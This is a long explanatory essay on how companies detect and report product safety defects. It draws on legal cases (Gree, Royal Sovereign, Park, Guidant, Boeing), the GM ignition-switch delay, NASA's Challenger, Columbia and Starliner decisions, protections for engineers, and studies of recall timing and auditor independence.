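For decades the CPSC enforced the reporting duty through civil penalties on companies. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (2025), amendments in 2008 allowed companies to be criminally sanctioned for late reporting, along with any director, officer or agent who "knowingly and willfully authorizes, orders, or performs" a violation. An individual can receive up to five years in prison.

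Prosecutors first used this power against Charley Loh, chief executive of Gree USA, and Simon Chu, its chief administrative officer. Both were part-owners of the company, which imported dehumidifiers made by its Chinese affiliate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*, by September 2012 they had received multiple reports that the machines were defective and could catch fire, and knew they had to report this immediately. They did not report it for at least six months and kept selling the machines. Prosecutors alleged that they didn't want to pay for a recall. The dehumidifiers were recalled in 2013 and eventually linked to more than 450 reported fires.

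A Los Angeles jury convicted both men in November 2023 of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the CPSC. It acquitted them of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Convicted in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. The government asked for ten years in prison for each man, and the defendants asked for probation. In June 2025, Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40. According to Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025), she called probation "unacceptable" and refused to treat Chu as a minor participant, because he owned a third of the company and knew about the problem. Both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and their appeals were pending in July 2025, according to Cooley's *Compliance Lessons From 1st-Ever Product Safety Sentences* (2025).

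The Gree companies paid $91 million in total, including a civil penalty of $15.45 million. At sentencing, the government calculated that dehumidifiers sold after the reporting deadline had a retail value of more than $306 million, about 20 times the civil penalty. The judge used a much lower figure for consumers' losses, but the comparison shows why a company with a popular product may not be deterred by a capped civil penalty, which executives can treat as a business cost more easily than the threat of prison.

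### Sixteen fires reported as two

Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey company, misled the CPSC about its portable air conditioners. Between 2008 and 2014 it sold more than 33,000 of them with a drain motor that could short-circuit and start a fire. In November 2010, according to court filings described by Retail & Consumer Products Law (2026), the company told the CPSC that it knew of two fires and had stopped selling the product. It actually knew of at least 16 fires and was still selling the air conditioners.

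In August 2016, a woman died of smoke inhalation and her two children were injured after her Royal Sovereign air conditioner caught fire. The company didn't recall the product until 2021, and it pleaded guilty in August 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Air Conditioner Recall Leads to Second-Ever Corporate Criminal CPSA Resolution* (2025) calls this only the second criminal resolution with a company under the Consumer Product Safety Act. On 28 April 2026, a judge sentenced Royal Sovereign to an $8 million fine and $395,786 in restitution, on top of a civil penalty of $16.025 million, the legal maximum.

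A regulator can make the final judgement well only if the company describes the problem honestly. CPSC staff who believed that two fires had occurred and sales had ended would have seen less urgency than staff who knew of 16 fires and continuing sales. Cruise similarly omitted from its crash reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Can executives be guilty without knowing?

The criminal provision used against Loh and Chu protects an executive who never heard about the defect. American food and drug law gives executives much less protection. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, after government inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse where the company stored food. Park said that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. Prosecutors had to show that his position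 gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. They didn't have to prove that he had intended the violation or taken part in it.

Lawyers call this rule the responsible corporate officer doctrine. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict Park without finding even negligence. Park was fined $250, which made a conviction without proof of knowledge easier to accept. But in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although they had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

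The same food and drug statute covers medical devices, but prosecutors charged only the company in the case against Guidant, a defibrillator maker that pleaded guilty in 2010. Some of its implanted defibrillators could short-circuit and fail to deliver a life-saving shock. Guidant redesigned one model in 2002 but kept selling units of the old design. It told doctors about the fault only in May 2005, after a 21-year-old patient had died and his doctors had pressed the company to disclose it.

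Guidant defended its silence on medical grounds, saying that failures were rare and that a warning might lead patients to have their devices replaced in operations that carried risks. That was a serious consideration, but a patient's doctor was in a better position to weigh it, and it did not excuse misleading the regulator. Guidant admitted that it had given the FDA a misleading report about its design change and had failed to notify the agency promptly of a correction to other models.

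Guidant agreed to pay about $296 million. Judge Donovan Frank at first rejected the plea agreement because it did too little to hold the company accountable, but accepted it in 2011 after the parties added three years of probation. No executive was prosecuted for the decision to keep doctors uninformed. Under *Park*, prosecutors can charge executives in that position, but they seldom do.

### What must directors know?

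Directors can also be liable under company law. In Delaware, they breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's main risks, or if they consciously ignore warnings from such a system. Shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf, though they rarely win.

Boeing's shareholders brought such a suit after the two 737 MAX crashes. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers but let the claims against its directors proceed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't regularly discuss it, and that managers had no set procedure for bringing safety problems to the board. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash as a publicity and litigation problem and did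 not look into the aircraft's safety. Zurn held that these facts, if true, would be enough to make the directors liable.

The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations were never proved. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, and the families of the dead received none of it. The settlement also required Boeing to add a director with safety experience and create an ombudsperson to hear certain employees' concerns.

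This duty requires directors to have a way to learn about serious safety problems and to respond to what they learn. They don't have to judge individual defects, and the ruling didn't make them liable for a mistaken engineering finding. The shareholders had to show bad faith, a much harder standard to meet than the reasonable-person test in the consumer product rule, so a board that set up a poor reporting system and honestly relied on it would probably not be liable.

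### Does the rule punish honest doubt?

A company that must report every plausible hazard will send in many false alarms. The government told the trial court in the Spectrum case that fewer than 20% of reports outside the fast-track programme, a simplified recall procedure, led the CPSC to find a substantial product hazard. If firms reported more doubtful cases, that share would presumably fall, and staff would have less time for the dangerous ones.

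Spectrum had evidence that the agency was already slow to respond to reports. In 2005, Applica had reported another coffeemaker, which could spray steam and hot coffee. By 2008 that model had failed 531 times, causing 45 burns and injuring several children, and the CPSC wrote that year that the risk did not require action. Spectrum argued that its carafes were no more dangerous, and that it could rely on this decision and on similar outcomes for other brands. It also complained that the "could create" test had no limit, since an envelope maker would have to report paper cuts in case a customer had haemophilia.

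The judge called Spectrum's complaints about vagueness and unfairness close to frivolous. His general answer was "when in doubt, report", by which he meant concrete doubt, based on factors like the number of failures and injuries. He thought Congress had accepted some over-reporting because manufacturers had easier access to the relevant information than consumers did. Spectrum's comparison with an earlier coffeemaker also worked against it in one respect, because Applica had reported that coffeemaker and the agency had then cleared it. In 2006, the CPSC had also published a settlement with another company, West Bend, over its alleged failure to report 169 broken carafe handles and two minor injuries.

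Spectrum had a point about guidance. It acknowledged that manufacturers never learn the true basis for the CPSC's decisions on other companies' products. If the agency published its reasons for clearing products, companies could learn which problems it considers minor and send it fewer needless reports.

The "no admission" clause makes it easier for a firm to report honestly, because it can describe the complaints and add that it considers the product safe. Agency staff can also close weak cases without a formal hearing, and the agency counts prompt reporting in a company's favour when it considers a plan to correct the product.

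The fast-track programme helps with clearer cases. A firm that reports a problem and is ready to start a consumer recall within 20 working days can normally avoid a preliminary finding that its product is hazardous. This saves staff time and gets products out of homes sooner. It also means some recalls take place without anyone deciding whether they were necessary, as with Tesla's software recalls. Spectrum used the programme in 2012 and called its recall a "strategic response to a lawsuit without merit".

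A company can still pay a civil penalty for an honest mistake, because the Act treats it as knowing what a reasonable person exercising due care would have known. Aroma may sincerely have believed its failed tests, but it had 23 complaints and a badly injured customer, and it could have reported them while still holding that belief. Criminal punishment requires a knowing and wilful violation, and in both the Gree and Royal Sovereign cases the defendants had concealed fires they knew about. The objection to penalizing honest mistakes is strongest for a small firm with one or two ambiguous complaints, which may not know whether it must report at all. For that firm, a short report that denies any defect is usually safer than silence, though it gives the agency another report to handle.

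## Inside a company, where does engineering judgement end and legal duty begin?

In a large manufacturer, engineers, managers and lawyers each know some of the facts about a defect, and one group's conclusion can decide the question for the others. General Motors engineers decided in 2005 that an ignition switch that turned too easily was not a safety issue, and GM did not report it to NHTSA until February 2014. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reported 124 deaths and 275 injuries linked to the switches.

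The account of what happened inside GM comes mainly from two sources. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall took so long, and his firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The *Verified Complaint* (2015) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York includes an agreement deferring GM's prosecution and a statement of facts that GM admitted were true.

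### "Customer convenience"

GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque to turn the ignition key from "Run" to "Accessory". The switch repeatedly fell short in the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002, but the engineer in charge approved it anyway because he didn't want to delay production or compromise the switch's electrical performance. In cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes while the car was moving.

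GM's engineers knew about the stalls but reasoned that drivers could still wrestle the cars to the side of the road, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM Authority (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that staff saw the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue. The people judging the stalls had missed that turning the key also cut power to the module that fires the airbags, though some GM employees had understood this since 2001. Boeing's safety board similarly did not know about the cracked MD-11 lug.

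Once GM had classed the switch as an inconvenience, it would make a repair only if it could justify the cost. In November 2004 the company opened the first of six engineering inquiries in five years, and closed it four months later because no remedy offered "an acceptable business case". GM also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the Senate that engineers argued about cost because they didn't realise they were dealing with a safety defect. One manager on the Cobalt objected because he thought that suddenly losing power steering and brakes could be dangerous and that GM should fix the switch whatever the cost, but his colleagues went ahead without a fix.

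He reached that view without thinking of the airbags, so ignorance about them can't fully explain the decision. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* similarly objects that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls. In 1977, an appeals court had also rejected a similar argument by GM about the Cadillac steering arm. In GM's favour, NHTSA had agreed in 2005 that a stall was not necessarily a safety defect. But in March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was, by itself, a safety-related defect. The ignition switch also caused a loss of power steering, among other problems, yet GM did not revisit its earlier decision.

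### Who could order a recall?

Under GM's written procedure, investigators first presented a suspected safety problem at a weekly meeting to three people: a safety or investigations director, the director of the recall process and a company lawyer. If those three saw a possible safety defect, a review committee made a preliminary decision. Three vice-presidents, sitting as the Executive Field Action Decision Committee, then made the final decision. No employee had authority to tell NHTSA about a safety defect until this committee had found one.

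A recall therefore needed agreement at every level, and any one level could end the process without one. In the summer of 2005, the ignition switch got only as far as the first meeting, where the decision-makers saw no safety concern and closed the matter. In 2007, after NHTSA asked about airbags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions, investigators brought the Cobalt failures to the same meeting but did not follow up. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as saying that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" without an identifiable decision-maker.

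In spring 2012, GM engineers visited a salvage yard to look for an electrical cause of the airbag failures. One noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, and a colleague got a fish-weighing scale from a bait shop to measure the force. In May, they confirmed with better equipment that most of the cars they tested from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below the specification. Staff then discussed the problem outside the formal recall process for over a year. They wanted an affordable remedy, enough spare parts and a full explanation of why later cars didn't have the fault. Those cars were different because the switch's engineer had ordered a stronger version in April 2006 without changing the part number. When the investigator asked him in 2012 about changes to the switch, he denied making any that mattered.

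The vice-presidents first considered the switch on 17 December 2013 and asked for more study. They voted for a recall on 31 January 2014, and GM notified NHTSA a week later. GM had told the agency in November that it reached a recall decision an average of 13 days after starting the formal process.

GM's staff kept the matter from the committee, which delayed the official decision that would start the company's count of five working days. Prosecutors instead counted from when certain employees knew that the switch could disable airbags, and said GM was about 20 months late. Under its consent order with NHTSA, GM paid $35 million, the maximum civil penalty. It also agreed not to delay a recall meeting on the grounds that it had not yet found the precise cause or a remedy. This commitment, which has no end date, separates the question of whether a defect is dangerous from whether the company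 is ready to repair it.

### The missing word "stall"

In February 2005, GM warned dealers that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident. The warning mentioned a possible "stall" and asked dealers to tell customers to lighten their key rings (Valukas, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, 2014). That December, GM replaced it with a formal bulletin, which also went to NHTSA. An early draft of the bulletin used "stall" but the final version did not, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). GM later admitted that a senior manager had kept the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention.

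Customers described the problem as stalling, but a dealer who searched GM's bulletins for "stall" would not find the remedy, a plastic insert that made the key harder to knock out of place. Only about 430 customers had received the insert by 2014. The recall eventually covered about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States.

GM's training encouraged the same caution more widely. NHTSA (2014) objected to materials that discouraged employees from writing words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety related". A 2008 presentation suggested "does not perform to design" in place of "defect". Part of this advice is defensible. "Does not perform to design" is a valid engineering finding. "Defect" also has a legal meaning, and an engineer who uses it loosely may state a conclusion that nobody has yet reached and give a plaintiff's lawyer useful evidence.

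But whoever makes the legal classification has to know what could happen to the people in the car. An engineer who can't write "dangerous" will find that harder to convey, and "stall" isn't a legal term. Some employees also took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers disapproved, although investigators never found an instruction not to take them. The consent order required GM to disavow the advice in its training and encourage staff to discuss defects and their consequences.

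### What the lawyers learned from lawsuits

GM's lawyers knew of accidents that its design engineers did not. By early 2011, lawyers handling crash claims, and the engineers who helped them, had noticed that several airbag failures involved some "anomaly" in the ignition switch. Outside lawyers warned that juries might award punitive damages. In July 2011, members of the legal department took the unusual step of arranging a meeting with GM's safety investigators, where an engineer showed photographs of three serious crashes. The investigator GM assigned had made little progress by March 2012, so the lawyer responsible for airbag claims called another meeting.

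At this stage the lawyers were pressing for progress more than the investigators were, but they pressed less after the engineers found the probable cause. In July 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. They answered that engineers were still looking for a solution, and the new lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, observes that junior lawyers tend to rely on the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain there is a problem.

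The decisive evidence came from the lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in Georgia in 2010 after her Cobalt crashed with its ignition in "Accessory". In April 2013 the lawyer showed the switch's engineer X-rays of two switches, one with a much longer internal plunger than the other. The next day the engineer took apart two switches himself and saw that the design had changed. He later said that he told two supervisors, who advised him to let the legal department handle it.

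A GM lawyer then hired an outside expert for the Melton case, and the company's own investigator understood that he should pause his work until the expert had finished. In June, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt left the road and its airbag did not inflate. By July, the expert had confirmed what the Meltons' lawyer already knew. GM settled the case for $5 million in August but did not start the formal recall process until November.

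### What does legal privilege protect?

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer secret if they were made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to employees well below senior management. The general counsel of Upjohn, a drug company, had sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials. The tax authorities could not demand the managers' answers, but they could ask them what had happened, because the privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts.

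If a GM engineer wrote to a company lawyer for advice because a switch turned at 10 newton-centimetres instead of 15, privilege might protect the message but not the torque measurement itself. GM could not refuse to report a safety defect to NHTSA just because its engineers had first described it to a lawyer.

Outsiders can find the difference hard to use, since they need to know enough to ask the right question. The Melton family's lawyer found the design change by comparing physical parts. In January 2015, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that GM could withhold notes and summaries of Valukas's interviews from people suing the company. The plaintiffs had his published report and could question the witnesses themselves, but could not easily check whether the report had left out something important.

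The case for letting lawyers lead an investigation is that employees may speak more openly and that lawyers know when a reporting duty begins. But legal privilege over what employees say belongs to the company, not to them. GM voluntarily gave prosecutors some privileged material, and it dismissed 15 people after the Valukas report. An engineer who understood this might be more careful with a company lawyer than with a colleague.

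Lawyers defending a lawsuit also have a different task from investigators protecting other drivers. A settlement can end the lawsuit without repairing any cars, and a company that waits for its courtroom expert may lose months. If lawyers control the investigation, they may also decide which facts reach the recall committee. The 2015 agreement required an independent monitor to check whether GM shared information from lawsuits with the people who decided on recalls. The monitor could not review whether individual recall decisions were correct, and GM could still withhold privileged documents.

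Valukas's own position illustrates the problem of filtered facts, because he was one of GM's lawyers in the settlement with prosecutors. His report found "a pattern of incompetence and neglect" but no deliberate cover-up. The Melton family's lawyers dispute this conclusion in ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue, says plaintiff's lawyer*. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) accused him of omitting evidence that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. GM's later admissions support parts of both accounts. Many engineers in 2005 seem to have sincerely misjudged the danger, but GM admitted that staff hid the defect from NHTSA after spring 2012.

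A sensible division would let lawyers advise on the reporting duty and defend the lawsuits while engineers continue their own investigation and send its results directly to the recall committee. The American Bar Association's model rules, which states adapt, usually require a company lawyer who knows that an employee is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial harm to take the matter to someone more senior. They also permit a lawyer to reveal confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

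### The night before the Challenger launch

Managers can also override an engineering finding without involving lawyers. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would not seal properly in the cold, and recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

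NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol asked for time to talk privately. Jerald Mason, its most senior manager there, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch, although the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson still objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so another manager signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

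The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that Thiokol's management had reversed its advice because it wanted to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' original recommendation against launching. The managers had effectively asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, when launch reviews normally required proof that it was safe.

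However, the engineers had not made the best use of their data, because they concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission included the undamaged flights and found heat damage on 3 of 20 launches at 66°F or above, but on all four launches below 66°F. An independent engineer with the authority to delay the launch could have asked for that comparison.

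### NASA's technical authority

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. NASA had seen foam break off on earlier flights and had come to treat it largely as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and destroyed the shuttle, killing its crew of seven.

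The board that investigated the accident proposed an independent technical authority for the shuttle. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would control exceptions to technical requirements and decide which events counted as anomalies. At GM, a similar body would have judged the stalls without having to find an acceptable business case for a repair.

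NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. These specialists report outside the project they check and do not depend on its budget. The project manager still makes the decision, but can accept a significant remaining safety risk only if the relevant authority agrees. If people's lives are at risk, those people or their representatives must also consent.

At NASA, anyone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or formally dissent. The dissenter and the decision-maker try to write down the facts and their positions together, then take the dispute to the next level of management. It can go as far as the administrator. The dissenter gets an answer from someone more senior, who may still agree with the original decision.

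Problems with Boeing's Starliner capsule tested this system in 2024. The capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June, but it leaked helium, and five of its manoeuvring thrusters failed during the approach. Boeing argued that it could still bring the crew home safely. NASA's engineers were less certain, because ground tests suggested that heat had deformed a seal in the thrusters, and nobody could confidently predict how the thrusters would perform on the return. In August, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

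The safe landing didn't prove NASA wrong, because a capsule with a one-in-20 chance of disaster would land safely 95% of the time. NASA had refused to repeat the mistake its managers made with Challenger, when they treated a lack of proven danger as proof of safety.

NASA's later review, published in February 2026, was more critical of what had happened before and during the flight. It found that investigations of thruster problems on earlier, uncrewed flights had stopped before establishing the causes, and that disagreements over how to return the crew had sometimes become unprofessional. NASA also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the earlier decision not to declare a mishap of that type.

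NASA's technical authorities may have helped it decide cautiously about the return, but they had not stopped it from launching a crew on a spacecraft with unexplained faults. The mishap category helps determine how independent an investigation will be, so letting people with a stake in the programme choose the category weakened the system.

### What can an overruled engineer do?

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other "appropriate" authority, when someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property. The word "appropriate" leaves some doubt about when to go to a regulator. State licensing boards enforce similar rules, and an engineer who ignores them can lose the right to practise.

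Most American engineers do not hold such a licence. States generally require a licence to offer engineering services to the public, but many exempt people who work for a manufacturer on its own products. The usual justification is that the manufacturer is already liable for those products and must follow safety regulations. But because of the exemption, an engineer at a carmaker who approves a switch that fails its specification may have no licence to lose.

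Massachusetts removed part of its licensing exemption after gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley killed one person in 2018. The NTSB found that no licensed professional engineer had reviewed the construction plans that led to the explosions, and the state began requiring one to approve certain gas projects. It is hard to say whether licensing would have changed GM's decision. The manager who wanted the switch fixed already believed it was dangerous. A licence would not have given him a vote on the recall, though it might have given him a stronger reason to take his concern outside the company.

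Federal laws protect employees who report safety problems in cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and consumer products. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, usually within 180 days, or 90 in aviation, and may win reinstatement and back pay. Since 2012, the law on cars has covered employees who give their employer or NHTSA information about any motor vehicle defect. On that wording, an engineer doesn't have to prove that the defect is safety-related, or wait for senior managers to agree that it is, before telling the agency.

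Retaliation cases can take years. John Barnett, a former Boeing quality manager, filed a complaint in 2017 that was still unresolved when he died in March 2024. Fear of retaliation can also discourage employees from raising concerns. Steven Oakley, who worked on GM's messages to dealers about the ignition switch, told investigators that he was reluctant to press safety concerns because he believed GM had pushed out his predecessor for doing so.

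Under a 2015 law, people in the car industry can also receive 10 to 30% of the penalties collected if their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In 2021, NHTSA paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported problems with how the company handled engine defects. A large reward may persuade someone to risk their career, but it comes years later and only if the government collects a penalty.

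### How much risk is acceptable?

One engineer can decide whether a switch meets its torque specification. Working out what happens when the switch turns may take several specialists, because a steering engineer may not know that the airbags also lose power. Estimating how often it happens requires complaints, repair records and crash reports from across the company. These are all engineering questions, and a lawyer or manager should not change the answers to suit a schedule or a lawsuit.

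Whether the resulting danger is an "unreasonable risk" is a legal question. Lawyers can explain the test, but the company should give them the engineering finding, including its uncertainties. If the engineers believe between 2 and 40 people will be injured, reporting only an average of 10 leaves out information that could change the decision.

Engineers have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. One group might tolerate a small risk of a stall because the car can usually coast to a stop, while another might object because the driver could be on a motorway or have children in the back. Further testing can reduce disagreement about the size of the risk, but not about whether saving a dollar a car justifies it. Legislatures and regulators decide part of that question for the public, and the people exposed to the risk can sometimes decide more of it for themselves.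 NASA, for example, asks its astronauts to consent to a known risk. GM told the public in 2005 that a Cobalt could shut off if the driver bumped the key, but it also told a newspaper that this was not a safety issue, and it did not warn drivers that their airbags could stop working.

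## Which arrangements bring safety defects to light sooner?

Cases like the GM ignition switch show how a company can misjudge a defect, but not whether a different arrangement would have caught it sooner. Answering that requires comparing arrangements, and researchers have made only a few useful comparisons. Most concern medical devices and cars, but the best-designed study is about factory pollution.

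### Managers deciding on a recall

Companies start nearly all American recalls of medical products themselves, George Ball of Indiana University notes in The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*. *The decision to recall* (Ball, Shah and Donohue, 2018) reports a behavioural experiment on how managers use that freedom. According to HealthExec, 167 product managers from a major device maker took part, and two later replications included 986 more participants.

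The managers were less willing to recall a device if physicians were likely to notice the defect. Relying on physicians makes sense only if they do notice, and a doctor who has never heard of a defect may blame its effects on the patient's illness. The managers were also less willing to act before anyone knew the cause. Knowing the cause can make a recall cheaper, but patients keep using the device while the cause is investigated. GM's staff similarly put off the ignition-switch recall partly because they wanted a full explanation first.

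Medical Xpress (2018) reports that gender, work experience and a manager's view of the firm's relationship with the FDA affected the decisions of intuitive managers, who are less inclined to reflect. Two managers could therefore read the same file and reach different decisions for no technical reason.

These were decisions in an experiment, so no patient could be hurt and nobody had a delivery date to meet. The participants in the main study also came from one company. The experiment had no correct answer to compare the decisions with, so it shows what sways managers but not how often they are wrong.

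### Two women on the board

Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021) analysed 4,271 medical product recalls from 2002 to 2013 in *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*. Firms with women on the board announced their most serious recalls 28 days (35%) sooner than firms with all-male boards, according to University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. These figures imply a delay of about 52 days instead of 80. These recalls were faster only when the board had at least two women, according to *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020), a public article by four of the researchers.

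The researchers compared each firm with itself as its board changed, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as one making riskier products than another. This method can't separate the effect of a board change from that of other changes made at the same time. A new chief executive might recruit women to the board and also reform the safety department, and the reform could be what speeds up the recalls. Nobody assigned directors to boards at random, so the study shows that female directors and faster recalls went together within firms, but not that one caused the other.

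The University of Notre Dame also reports that firms with female directors less often hid minor defects from regulators when they could have. This finding relates more directly to negative determinations, but it is harder to establish because the data consist of recalls, and the researchers had to infer how many defects went unrecalled.

### Which car recalls do companies volunteer?

Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares*, studied recalls by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. Carmakers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls, while the government was more likely to start large recalls, recalls of older models and recalls at financially weak firms. The government's recalls also involved less hazardous defects, which suggests that companies usually acted on obvious dangers but resisted when a recall was expensive and the danger was debatable.

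The regulator can influence recalls that it doesn't formally start. In 2019, NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency. According to the audit, manufacturers often chose to recall after discussions with NHTSA, before it pursued an investigation. A count of "voluntary" recalls therefore overstates how many recalls companies start unprompted.

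Companies may also time their recalls strategically. *Hiding in the Herd* found that car recalls come in clusters, in which a first recall sets off others, and that the stock market penalty varies with a firm's place in the cluster. A company that has already decided on a recall may gain by waiting for a competitor to announce one first. Shared suppliers could explain some clusters without strategic timing, since a defective part such as Takata's inflator obliges several carmakers to issue recalls at once.

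### Late reports on medical devices

The largest study of delay appeared in the medical journal *The BMJ* in March 2025. American researchers compared the date a manufacturer said it had learned of an adverse event with the date the FDA received the report, which is normally due within 30 days. They examined more than 4.4 million reports filed by 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. The counts below come from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

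| Time from company's knowledge to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline includes reports without a usable date. About 600,000 of the reports with usable dates (16%) were late, and two-thirds of those took more than six months.

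About 7% of all death reports reached the FDA late, compared with 14% of malfunction reports. But among dated reports, 22.4% of those for the riskiest class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the least risky class.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. MedTech Dive lists BD, Medtronic, Dentsply, Abbott and Boston Scientific among the firms with the most late reports, though large companies tend to have more simply because they file more reports overall. The researchers argued from these results that manufacturers can report on time. They wanted the FDA to send warning letters, follow up with enforcement, and perhaps publish a list of manufacturers with several late reports.

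BD told MedTech Dive that the reports came from a review of 2 million service records dating back to 2018, connected with an inspection in March 2020, and that they were not delayed reports of customer complaints. If so, BD has more late reports than a company that never searched its old files, partly because it searched and reported what it found. This doesn't excuse the original omission, since BD had the records all along, but it makes the number of late reports a poor measure of concealment.

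The study also depends on dates that the manufacturers supplied. It measures how long companies take to file reports, so it can't include an event that a company never reported because a qualified employee judged that the device wasn't to blame.

### When the polluter stopped choosing the auditor

None of these studies changed who made the decision. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer by changing who chose and paid factories' pollution auditors. Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and the plants normally hired the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

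About half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the old rules reported paying their auditors 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' readings earned more.

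Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and other particles in the air, while back-checks at the same plants found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

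Pollution fell too, but the evidence is weaker. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of values, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

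The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The researchers also warn that the results might fade after two years, for instance if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

### Could the same reform work for defects?

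The experiment supports the idea that assessors who depend on a company for future work have a reason to please it, and that removing this dependence can change what they report. Engineers and managers who decide whether their employer's product is dangerous depend on the company even more than a hired auditor does.

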